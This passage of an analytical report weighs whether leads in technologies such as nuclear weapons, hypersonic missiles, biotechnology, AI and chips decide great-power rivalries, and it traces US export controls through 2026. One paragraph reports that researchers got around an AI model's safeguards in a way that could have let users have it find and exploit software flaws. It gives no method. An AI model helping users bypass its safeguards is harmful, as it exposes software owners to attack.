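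In a rivalry, the value of a lead in a technology depends on what would have changed if the rival had got it a year earlier, and the value of a monopoly depends on what would have changed if the rival had kept it to itself for good.

Nuclear weapons changed how great powers could fight each other without settling which of them led. The value of a one-year lead depended on when it came. A German bomb in the summer of 1944 might have reversed the Second World War in Europe. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. A year's lead was worth much less after the war. The United States alone had the bomb until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and four years of monopoly did not make Stalin leave Eastern Europe or stop him from blockading West Berlin in 1948. A Soviet test a year earlier would probably have changed little. A permanent American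 monopoly would have changed a great deal once the stockpile grew from a few bombs to thousands. Instead, both sides became able to strike back after an attack, and a larger arsenal then brought little further advantage.

The Royal Navy completed HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906. The ship carried ten heavy guns, where earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. It made every existing battleship look obsolete, including Britain's own, and so cancelled part of Britain's lead over Germany. Yet if Germany had built such a ship a year earlier, Britain would very likely have caught up before Germany had a fleet of them, because British yards were larger and had built *Dreadnought* in little more than a year. A permanent monopoly would have let Germany cut off the imported food Britain depended on, but it is hard to see how any country could have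 kept one, since American and Japanese designers were already working on similar ships. Britain and Germany both built many dreadnoughts, Britain kept its lead, and their one major fleet battle, at Jutland in 1916, did not decide the war.

Being a year ahead or behind in electricity would have made little difference. The first industrial dynamo appeared in the 1870s, and Ding and Dafoe date the full effect on manufacturing productivity to the 1920s. Going without electricity permanently would have ruined any great power, since its factories, communications and navy would all have fallen behind at the same time. But no country could have monopolised it, because the knowledge spread too widely. Between 1872 and 1882, twelve journals devoted to electricity appeared in seven cities, from Chicago to St Petersburg. Russia came closest to going without electricity, and it lacked industry rather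 than knowledge.

In each of these cases, a permanent monopoly would have been decisive, but no state managed to keep one. A one-year lead would have decided little, except perhaps during a world war.

### The case for skill over equipment

Some scholars doubt that better weapons decide battles. Biddle, who teaches at Columbia University, made the best-known case in his 2004 book *Military Power*. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he sorted existing theories of victory by whether they credit larger numbers, better technology or better *force employment*, the doctrine and tactics an army uses. Biddle favours force employment. Since the First World War, he argues, competent armies have survived modern firepower by spreading out, hiding, taking cover and moving in small groups while other troops fire to suppress the enemy. Better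 weapons change the fighting little when both armies can do this, but an army that cannot suffers more with each improvement in weapons.

Biddle tested the theory on battles that should have favoured rival theories. According to *Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review of the book, these were the German breakthrough on the Somme in 1918, Britain's failed attempt to break out of Normandy in Operation Goodwood in 1944, and the American-led defeat of Iraq in 1991. In Goodwood, Britain had far more tanks and aircraft than the defenders but lost over a third of all its armour on the continent in three days. Biddle also used battle statistics and computer simulation, and the reviewer judged that his theory did better than the alternatives throughout.

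Biddle applied the argument to Ukraine in an article in Military Times. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half the tanks they started the war with, but Germany lost 113 per cent of its starting number in 1943 alone, and few people called the tank obsolete then. Ukrainian artillery was causing about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. Biddle reads these figures as steady growth rather than a revolution.

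The tank comparison is the stronger of Biddle's two measures. The artillery figure depends on Ukraine's own estimate of Russian losses and on an assumption that artillery caused 85 per cent of them. The figure of eight is also well over twice the three he compares it with. He wrote before both armies began using millions of cheap attack drones. Still, the front moved slowly over the next two years, as his theory predicts when both sides adapt.

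Readers of Biddle's *Military Power* disagree about how much weight it gives to technology. Richard Kugler's 2005 review took the book to mean that force employment counts for as much as numbers and technology. *Biddle* (2006), an admirer's post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, pointed out that Biddle allows for exceptions and thinks advanced technology would probably have beaten Iraq in 1991 however the armies had fought. Even the moderate reading casts doubt on claims that a weapon is decisive. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* repeats Biddle's list of six innovations that military thinkers overrated at the time: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the aeroplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb.

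Biddle's argument applies to only part of the rivalry, because he wrote about land battles of medium and high intensity. It is most relevant to claims about weapons, only partly relevant to productivity, and not relevant to a state's power to withhold chips. Biddle argues that economic strength is a poor guide to military strength if an army fights badly. Michael Beckley, whom Ding and Dafoe cite, studied hundreds of battles and wars from 1898 to 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies tended to fight more effectively. Both may be right, since a productive economy can probably also train better soldiers.

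Researchers on military AI have reached conclusions compatible with Biddle's. Black (2026) argues in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* that AI's effect on the military balance will depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as on the technology. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) advise the American armed forces to use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, the practice of giving subordinates an aim and letting them choose how to reach it. They add that the forces might have to change important parts of how they operate to benefit.

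### Whether AI is an exception

The usual reply is that AI differs from every earlier case because it could speed up all other research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes a race but sets out the reasoning. AI systems help to write AI software and to design and produce chips. Better systems do this work better, so each round of progress makes the next one faster. Researchers call the result an "intelligence explosion". In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

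If that happened, an enemy would have much less time to adapt. Biddle argues that armies survive new weapons because they have a few months or years to work out a countermeasure, but the leader in AI might have its next weapon ready by then. AI might also improve the planning and training that he considers more important than equipment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger claim from a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against nuclear deterrents.

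Suppose AI makes research ten times faster, and one state gets it a year before its rival. After that year, the leader has done ten years' worth of ordinary research and the follower one, a gap of nine years. If both then advance at the faster rate, the gap stays the same size, but the follower reaches any given point only about eleven months after the leader. The leader's advantage during those eleven months depends on how fast it can build. If factories and procurement offices work at their old pace, it will have eleven months' worth of new equipment, however good the designs are. If AI speeds up production as well, it could have a new arsenal. Cyberweapons are an exception because software doesn't need a factory.

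Sceptics dispute several steps in this reasoning. Rendall and colleagues report the objections that good ideas must still pass through procurement and production, and that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues against dismissing the nuclear revolution, the change that nuclear weapons brought to war between great powers. He thinks even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would struggle to overcome some of the countermeasures that protect a nuclear force.

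Whether a lead in AI is decisive depends on its size. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine a scale on which today's best AI is at level 1. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one that is only slightly behind. Comparing a state's advanced AI with today's AI therefore overstates its advantage if the rival is also advancing.

Nuclear retaliation is the hardest obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that a state seeking such an advantage would have to reduce the expected damage from a retaliatory strike to a level it could tolerate, which would require several difficult technical conditions to hold at once. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, AI will either leave nuclear deterrence intact, in which case the winner of the race will not rule the world, or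 undermine it, in which case AI is a grave danger whoever wins.

The economic version of the argument avoids the nuclear obstacle. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes a gap between two economies that keeps widening, leaving the follower less and less able to compete. This could happen without AI improving itself. A firm with widely used products collects data that improves them, and the profits pay for more data centres. In the report's simulations, which covered many different assumptions, either technology spreads to the follower and the early lead fades, or the feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. The removal test gives opposite answers in the two cases, so a follower who waits to find out which one applies may find out too late. The report calculates that the follower gets much higher returns by acting while the gap is small.

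That argument for urgency carries risks of its own. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), argues that an all-out race becomes dangerous because states expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends that the United States strengthen its AI industry against attack and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, whichever country reaches AGI first.

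## Hypersonic weapons and biotechnology put to the test

Russia and China put hypersonic weapons into service six or seven years before the United States did. The results of that head start are already visible, so it is a direct test of the premise that some technologies decide which state leads. Biotechnology is harder to judge, since the American commission that argued for its importance expects most of the benefits in the 2030s or later.

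### Manoeuvre matters more than speed

The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025) distinguishes two main kinds of hypersonic weapon. A *glide vehicle* flies without an engine after a rocket releases it, while a *hypersonic cruise missile* stays powered by an engine that draws in air. Both travel at about a mile a second or more.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that a glide vehicle reaches its target in minutes, where an aircraft takes hours, but no sooner than a ballistic warhead. Its advantage over the warhead is that it can turn, so the defender cannot predict its path early in the flight and send an interceptor to meet it. It also flies lower, so the Earth's curve hides it from ground radar for longer.

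Air resistance slows a hypersonic glide vehicle and heats it to as much as 3,000° Fahrenheit (about 1,650° Celsius). Engineers need many flight tests to learn how its materials and electronics perform under these conditions.

### Who has them

On 27 December 2019 the Russian military announced that it had activated two long-range missiles carrying Avangard, a glide vehicle with a nuclear warhead. China's DF-17, a medium-range missile that can carry a glide vehicle, entered service in 2020, according to the Pentagon as cited in the Romanian newspaper Gândul's article *Armata SUA a activat prima baterie de rachete hipersonice Dark Eagle*.

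The United States Army planned to field its first battery of Dark Eagle, a ground-launched missile with a conventional glide vehicle, in fiscal year 2023. Aborted tests delayed it, and the Army also missed a second deadline in September 2025. On 19 November 2026 Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the programme, said, "It is fully fielded. It is ready to go." He would not say when or where the battery was fielded, according to Freedom Bunker's *Army Declares Dark Eagle Hypersonic Battery "Ready To Go"* (2026). A month earlier Bloomberg had reported that the unit still needed more training and maintenance work, and Lozano stopped short of calling that report wrong.

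One battery has four launchers and up to eight missiles, which would be slow to replace. Lockheed Martin can build only six or seven a year, about half the Navy's target of twelve, according to a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, covered by DefenseScoop (2026). The Army and Navy share that production line, and officials from both services told GAO that the assembly instructions were too complex for the average worker to follow. The Army's second battery will be at least six months late, according to Breaking Defense (2026), and the Navy is 24 months behind in preparing three destroyers to carry its version of the missile, according to GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026). The Air Force is developing a hypersonic cruise missile and wants results from at least three flight tests before it decides whether to start buying in fiscal 2027.

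The Pentagon spent more than $12 billion on hypersonic weapons between 2018 and January 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Army Misses '25 Deadline for Fielding Hypersonic Missile* (Reyner, 2026). The Army alone plans to spend over $10 billion on 48 missiles and their ground equipment, or more than $200 million per missile, although the missile itself costs about $15 million.

Army officials reasonably defended the delays in Military Times' *US Army's first hypersonic battery to be fully equipped by December* (2025), saying that missile programmes typically take about ten years and that Dark Eagle had just passed five. The original schedule was unusually short because officials believed they were in a race.

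### The comparison with ballistic missiles

In January 2023 the US Congressional Budget Office compared hypersonic missiles with an older alternative, ballistic missiles whose warheads can steer as they near the target. According to ExecutiveGov, the office estimated that buying 300 hypersonic missiles and maintaining them for twenty years would cost $17.9 billion, about a third more than the $13.4 billion for the same number of ballistic missiles.

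CBO found that hypersonic missiles would probably be no more likely than ballistic missiles to get past defences, unless the enemy had highly effective long-range defences that hit warheads in space, halfway through their flight. The United States has invested more than any other country in such defences, so the case for glide vehicles is stronger for Russia and China, which have to get past them, than for the United States. Journalists disagreed about what CBO had concluded. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that hypersonic missiles would do somewhat better than ballistic ones, while the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Faces Wins, Losses With Hypersonic Weapons* reported that they would probably do worse.

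According to CBO's summary of *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives*, American hypersonic missiles would mainly help against targets that are both well defended and extremely urgent, such as a mobile launcher about to fire. A hypersonic missile could hit such a target from thousands of miles away in 15 to 30 minutes. For the many missions that are less urgent, the Air Force has a stealthy, much slower cruise missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres that costs about $1.4 million.

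### Interception in Ukraine and Israel

Russia first fired its Kinzhal missile at Ukraine in March 2022 and advertised it as an unstoppable hypersonic weapon. In May 2023 Ukrainian crews shot one down over Kyiv with a Patriot, an American air defence system first deployed in the 1980s and much upgraded since. The Pentagon confirmed the interception. In August 2024 General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said Ukraine had shot down 28 of 111 Kinzhals.

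He also reported that Ukraine had stopped only about one in twenty of Russia's ordinary Iskander ballistic missiles. The supposedly more advanced Kinzhals got through less often, probably because Russia aimed many of them at Kyiv, where Ukraine kept its Patriots, and fired Iskanders at cities and bases that had none.

Later evidence from Ukraine supports the point about manoeuvre. In 2025 Ukrainian officials reported that Russia had modified its missiles to swerve or dive steeply in the last seconds of flight. Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles then fell from 37 per cent in August to 6 per cent in September, although the missiles were no faster than before. Ukraine was also short of interceptors, so the manoeuvres may explain only part of the fall.

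Iran said it fired Fattah missiles, which it calls hypersonic, at Israel in June 2025. Israeli and American defences stopped most of the ballistic missiles Iran launched in that twelve-day war, though dozens got through. Neither the Fattah nor the Kinzhal is a good guide to how Avangard or the DF-17 would perform. The Kinzhal is a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft, and many analysts doubt that it belongs in the same class as a long-range glide vehicle. Still, both wars show that speed alone does not make a missile unstoppable.

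### What the head start brought

Russia's lead in hypersonic weapons gave it very little new power. The rocket that carries Avangard can carry six ordinary nuclear warheads, but reports indicate that it holds only one glide vehicle. Russia thus traded six warheads per rocket for one that is harder to stop, although the United States relies on nuclear deterrence rather than missile defence to counter Russia's long-range missiles. President Putin explained Avangard as a response to the American withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that limited missile defences, which makes it a safeguard against future American defences.

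China gained more. The DF-17 has a range of 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres, enough to reach American bases in Japan, and American officials think its glide vehicle could evade the defences there. Without it, China could still attack those bases with its many ballistic missiles, but the defenders would stop more of them. In a short war over Taiwan, the United States could therefore lose more aircraft and runways in the first days. This is a serious local advantage, but it has not changed which state leads, and the United States has had six years to work on countermeasures.

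The strongest official claim came from Thomas Modly, then acting Secretary of the Navy, who said in January 2020 that hypersonic weapons could "pose an existential threat to our nation". Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service reply that a nuclear glide vehicle poses no new threat beyond that of other nuclear missiles, and that conventional ones threaten no country's existence. Pentagon officials argue more modestly that these weapons can hit priority targets quickly without being stopped by enemy defences. CBO's work supports this claim for a small set of targets. Admiral Charles Richard, then commander of American nuclear forces, declined in 2020 to call the contest an arms race and described it as a competition like any other.

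Hypersonic weapons could do harm without giving anyone a lead. If each side has missiles that can destroy the other's most valuable targets within minutes, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis. Being ahead does not remove that danger and may make the rival more nervous.

### The case for biotechnology

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) in 2021 and appointed eleven commissioners, including four of its own members. After two years of work and interviews with more than 1,800 people, they published *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* in April 2025. They concluded that China had treated biotechnology as a strategic priority for twenty years and that the United States had about three years to respond. If China reached the field's coming breakthrough first, they wrote, the United States would "never catch up." They asked Congress for at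 least $15 billion over five years, along with measures to slow China down.

There is strong evidence of Chinese progress in biotechnology. Companies headquartered in China launched 3 per cent of the world's clinical trials in 2013 and 28 per cent in 2023. Between 2010 and 2023, Chinese researchers' share of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms for specific purposes, rose from 13 to 60 per cent, while American researchers' share fell from 45 to 7 per cent. Of the American biopharmaceutical companies surveyed by a trade group in 2024, 79 per cent depended on Chinese contractors for some of their manufacturing.

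The commissioners claim that biotechnology leads to power by all three routes. They imagine genetically enhanced Chinese soldiers and engineered germs, which would change battles. They cite an estimate that by 2030 manufacturers will use living cells extensively in industries worth nearly $30 trillion, which would change the whole economy. But most of their argument is about control of an input. In their opening scenario, researchers in Shanghai find a cure for cancer and American patients come to depend on it. China then withholds the cure during a crisis over Taiwan, and crowds in American cities demand that the government abandon the island.

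The commissioners support this scenario with a precedent. In late 2024 China cut off American access to gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The United States Geological Survey estimated that a complete cut-off could reduce American output by $3.4 billion, about 0.01 per cent of the economy. The commissioners say a loss in biotechnology would be much worse. That is plausible if patients could not get their medicines, but the metals example is weak evidence for it.

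The United States would depend on China for some common medicines even if it led the world in gene editing. Chinese firms control the starting materials for 94 per cent of amoxicillin, an antibiotic, and 70 per cent of acetaminophen (paracetamol), according to Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security*. Both are old drugs, and American producers began moving their manufacture abroad in the 1990s because the chemistry is toxic. The commissioners concede that biotechnology "alone cannot solve" the weaknesses in the medicine supply, and that the country also needs ways to make generic drugs at home.

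### Laws, and much less money

Congress and the administration have moved faster to hold China back than to spend money. President Trump signed the BIOSECURE Act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. According to Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law In The United States* (2026), the act bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern", and from hiring contractors who use such equipment or services for government work. The White House budget office has until 18 December 2026 to publish the first list of these companies.

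WuXi AppTec is a Chinese contractor that makes ingredients for many American drugs. The commissioners had called it biotechnology's equivalent of Huawei, the telecommunications company that Washington has restricted for years. In June 2026, the Pentagon put WuXi AppTec on a separate list of Chinese military companies. According to The Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026), the company sued within three days, a federal court granted a preliminary injunction in August, and the Pentagon removed it from the list. The Pentagon may list it again.

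On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed a rule that would ban certain American investments in Chinese biotechnology, extending a programme that already covered chips and AI. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a step towards medicines "researched, developed, and made in America" (Select Committee on the CCP, *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains*, 2026). Large drug companies could still license drugs from Chinese firms under the rule (Liu, *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*, 2026). A separate bill would bring those licences under review.

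By January 2026, the government had enacted 21 provisions and taken nine executive actions based on the commission's advice, according to NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026). The commission's chairman, Senator Todd Young, and vice chair still wrote that "the United States is losing". The larger spending proposals had stalled. Lawmakers introduced a bill for an investment fund in December 2025, and as of June 2026 the country had no national biotechnology strategy, according to NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China*. Before the commission reported, Congress had provided $400 million for a network of plants where companies could test large-scale production. The programme had announced three plants, but none was running. The drug company AstraZeneca alone pledged in January 2026 to invest $15 billion in China, the same sum the commissioners wanted from Congress.

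### Who is ahead in drugs and biomanufacturing

Drug licensing, in which one company pays another for the right to develop, make or sell its drug, is the best current measure of inventive strength because the buyer stakes its own money on the science. Chinese firms accounted for 5 per cent of the deals with at least $50 million paid upfront in 2022, and 42 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, according to NSCEB (2025). Other measures show the same direction but a smaller share. The investment bank Jefferies calculated that drugs from China accounted for a third of the industry's licensing spending in 2025, according to BioPharma Dive. Fierce Biotech's *Despite geopolitical pressures, China biotech deals remain at pace* cites a broader count that includes acquisitions, in which deals involving China rose from 9 per cent of total value in 2022 to 21 per cent by November 2025.

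These deals also weaken the commission's scenario. When a Chinese company licenses a drug to a Western one, the Western company gains rights that make the drug harder to withhold. Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau told a congressional commission in June 2025 that both sides needed the arrangement. In *How China's Biotech Is Changing Global Ecosystems*, he writes that Western companies have $250 billion worth of drug patents about to expire, while Chinese companies are short of venture capital and want foreign currency and partners for late-stage trials. The Western company's control is less secure if its Chinese partner still makes the drug, so the terms of each contract matter.

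China is building faster than the United States in biomanufacturing, which uses living cells to make chemicals and materials as well as drugs. In 2025 the Chinese government announced partnerships with 43 companies to build pilot plants, and it had earlier published a list of 32 molecules it wanted firms to produce this way. The United States still has more biotechnology patents and companies, by the commission's April 2025 count, and capital markets four times the size of China's. China also depends on the United States. The commission cites an estimate that up to 80 per cent of China's life science research relies on American biological data.

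### A field without a finishing line

A country cannot win at biotechnology the way it could win the race to the Moon. The commissioners' examples include drought-resistant seeds, replacement organs, data storage in DNA and proteins that separate rare earths from mining waste, and success in one of these gives limited help in the others. The commissioners predict an "inflection point" and a "ChatGPT moment" for biology but do not say how to recognise either. Their forecasts run from domestic production of critical chemicals by 2035 to mining on the Moon with microbes in the 2050s, so it is hard to see why three years should settle the contest.

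The commissioners answer that AI is speeding up biology and that early leaders accumulate data, factories and skilled workers. The argument has some merit, because WuXi AppTec's experience makes it quick and hard to replace, and other countries would need years to build similar capacity. But China's own rise counts against the claim that a follower can never catch up, since its companies' share of clinical trials rose from 3 to 28 per cent in ten years. The commissioners also recall that the United States fell behind in military aviation before the First World War but had enormous advantages in the air by the Second.

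The COVID-19 pandemic, the worst in a century, came close to a natural experiment. Regulators in the United States and Europe authorised the first messenger RNA vaccines in December 2020. China did not authorise one of its own until March 2023, and until then it relied on older kinds of vaccine, which worked less well. The lead of more than two years saved many lives and earned a few companies tens of billions of dollars, but it did not noticeably change the balance of power between the United States and China.

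Neither technology therefore meets the standard for being decisive. Hypersonic missiles can strike within minutes, but they can hit only a small number of targets, most of which a rival could hit by other means. Biotechnology could change almost every industry, but slowly enough for other countries to copy or buy much of what the leader invents. A technology with the breadth of biotechnology and the speed of a weapon could meet the standard, and people who fear an intelligence explosion expect roughly that of AI.

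Young's reply, according to IANS's *China outpacing US in biotech race*, is that China has a familiar plan to corner the market and then "strangle supply chains", which makes this "a race we cannot afford to lose". In BioSpace's *China poses increasing security risk as US biotech innovation edge erodes*, Caitlin Frazer, the commission's executive director, described the danger more concretely as dependence on "a potential adversary for life-sustaining medications". Most objections to the race don't apply to her concern, because a government can reduce that dependence with stockpiles, spare factories and suppliers in friendly countries, whether or not its scientists make the next discovery first.

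## Microelectronics and the attempt to hold a rival back

With chips, China is already in the position that Young and his fellow commissioners fear the United States will reach with medicines. Chinese firms cannot make the most advanced chips in quantity, and the United States and a few allies control most of what those firms would need to do so. Since 2022, Washington has used that control to slow Chinese work on AI, so chips offer the best evidence on whether a state can deliberately hold a rival back.

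### Who makes an AI chip

A *chokepoint* is a stage in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. AI chip production has several. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and its main American competitors are AMD and Google. None of the three owns a factory that can make these chips, so they send their designs to a foundry, nearly always TSMC in Taiwan.

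TSMC builds each chip in dozens of layers by projecting patterns of light onto a silicon wafer, a process called *lithography*. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let it ship one to China. AI chips also need *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market.

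Copying any of these stages takes many years, because much of the knowledge lies in the experience of engineers and specialised suppliers. An EUV machine is therefore much harder to copy than a published AI model, which anyone can download in an afternoon.

Compute limits both the training and the use of AI. Suppose training a model takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ a second, but large groups of chips may manage only a third of their peak speed. A company with 100,000 H100s would need nearly a year. One with 50,000 would need nearly two, by which time its competitors would have released something better. Better algorithms could make up some of the difference, though the larger company can usually adopt those too. A country short of chips can also run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, because a trained model uses compute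 for every answer it produces. Analysts often count compute in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would do the same work.

### From a few generations ahead to the largest possible lead

For many years the United States let China buy chips and chipmaking tools that were a few generations old. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), delivered on 16 September, Sullivan said this policy was no longer enough. He described it as a "sliding scale" on which the United States had to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic chips, which process data, and memory chips, which store it.

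Under a sliding scale, China may buy a better chip whenever the best American chip improves, so it stays a roughly constant distance behind. If the limit stays fixed, the gap grows every year. The new aim also set no point at which officials could call the lead sufficient.

Sullivan justified the change by calling these chips "foundational" to other technologies. He suggested that eighty per cent of America's success would depend on twenty per cent of the technologies, a ratio borrowed from the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb, without evidence that it applied here. He also said that Russia was putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment after that year's sanctions. He concluded that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries and, over time, weakening their forces. Russia was a poor guide to China, however, because it had almost no modern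 chip industry of its own.

### The controls from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rules three weeks later, on 7 October 2022. They required a licence, which officials would normally refuse, to sell China the best AI chips or the equipment to make advanced chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says one aim was to strangle China's AI and supercomputing industries. It also says the rules covered the whole country because controls on military buyers alone would not work. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives the army access to the best commercial technology.

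The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore made versions with slower connections for China, the A800 and H800, and DeepSeek used H800s to train the model behind its success in January 2025. Officials had also underestimated how far a company could get by combining many weaker chips, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

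In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection-speed test and, in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), tightened the limits on equipment. A few weeks earlier, Huawei had released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest foundry. The 2022 rules were meant to keep Chinese foundries at the older 14- or 16-nanometre generations. *All In*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, called the 2023 package a big bet that time and innovation favoured the United States, even though China would now try harder to replace American technology.

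The December 2024 round of export controls cut off advanced high-bandwidth memory. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, it also added 140 companies to the Entity List and exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted similar controls. American firms need a licence to supply buyers on the Entity List. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers for buying chips. The rule also covered the *weights* of some advanced models, which are the learned numbers that determine what a model does.

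The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allies. In April it had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the 2023 limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales.

### Selling the H200

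On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an improved H100, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into law in January. Officials now consider each application on its merits, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000. This measure is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores about 15,800. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, scores about 40,000, and officials still presume refusal for chips that powerful.

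The seller must show that exports will not delay American orders and that shipments to China will not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country. At the same time, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips, according to JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government collects its share when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing.

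By late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, the Rubin family. Trump had therefore returned to something close to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected, but with a fee.

### Eighteen days of limits on American models

In June 2026 the US government extended export controls from chips to AI models. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, an American AI developer, requiring a licence before any foreign citizen, anywhere in the world, could use its Mythos and Fable models. The order included Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), it followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. This could have let users direct the models to find unknown software flaws and write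 code to exploit them.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos, and on 30 June the government lifted the remaining restrictions. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. After Anthropic restored access, Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) described a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

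The legal basis was doubtful. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely is not an export. The letter relied partly on rules about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but it also applied to people in Canada and Britain. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court. The order makes more sense as an emergency response to a dangerous capability than as a measure against China, but foreign customers learned from it that Washington could cut them off overnight.

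### The rules in late 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them. After the 2023 rules, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, because data centres there could sell computing time to Chinese customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the practice as apparently legal, although the 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China.

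Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in any data centre in the world that provides significant compute to large Chinese customers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million TPP (total processing performance), counted across linked data centres. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule applies even after a chip is sold, so a data centre that later takes on such customers must get a licence then. Data centres that already served them must get a licence within 90 days of 19 November or face future export restrictions. Systems that only recommend products or videos are exempt.

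Most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence for advanced chips, unless their parent company is American. The bureau maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of the firms involved. It also formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights.

| What a Chinese company might want | Position in early December 2026 |
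|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell or Rubin chips | Officials presume refusal |
| Nvidia's H200 | Case-by-case licences, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Advanced high-bandwidth memory | Controlled since December 2024 |
| Rented compute abroad | Data centre's chips need a licence above 12 million TPP |
| EUV lithography machines | No sales, under Dutch controls |

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it told analysts that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

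### Denying chips or creating dependence

These reversals reflect two ideas of what winning means. People who favour *denial* want China to have as little advanced compute as possible. Sullivan's 2022 speech is the clearest official statement of this position, which many members of Congress from both parties share. David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that scale matters increasingly in frontier AI, because a company with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems.

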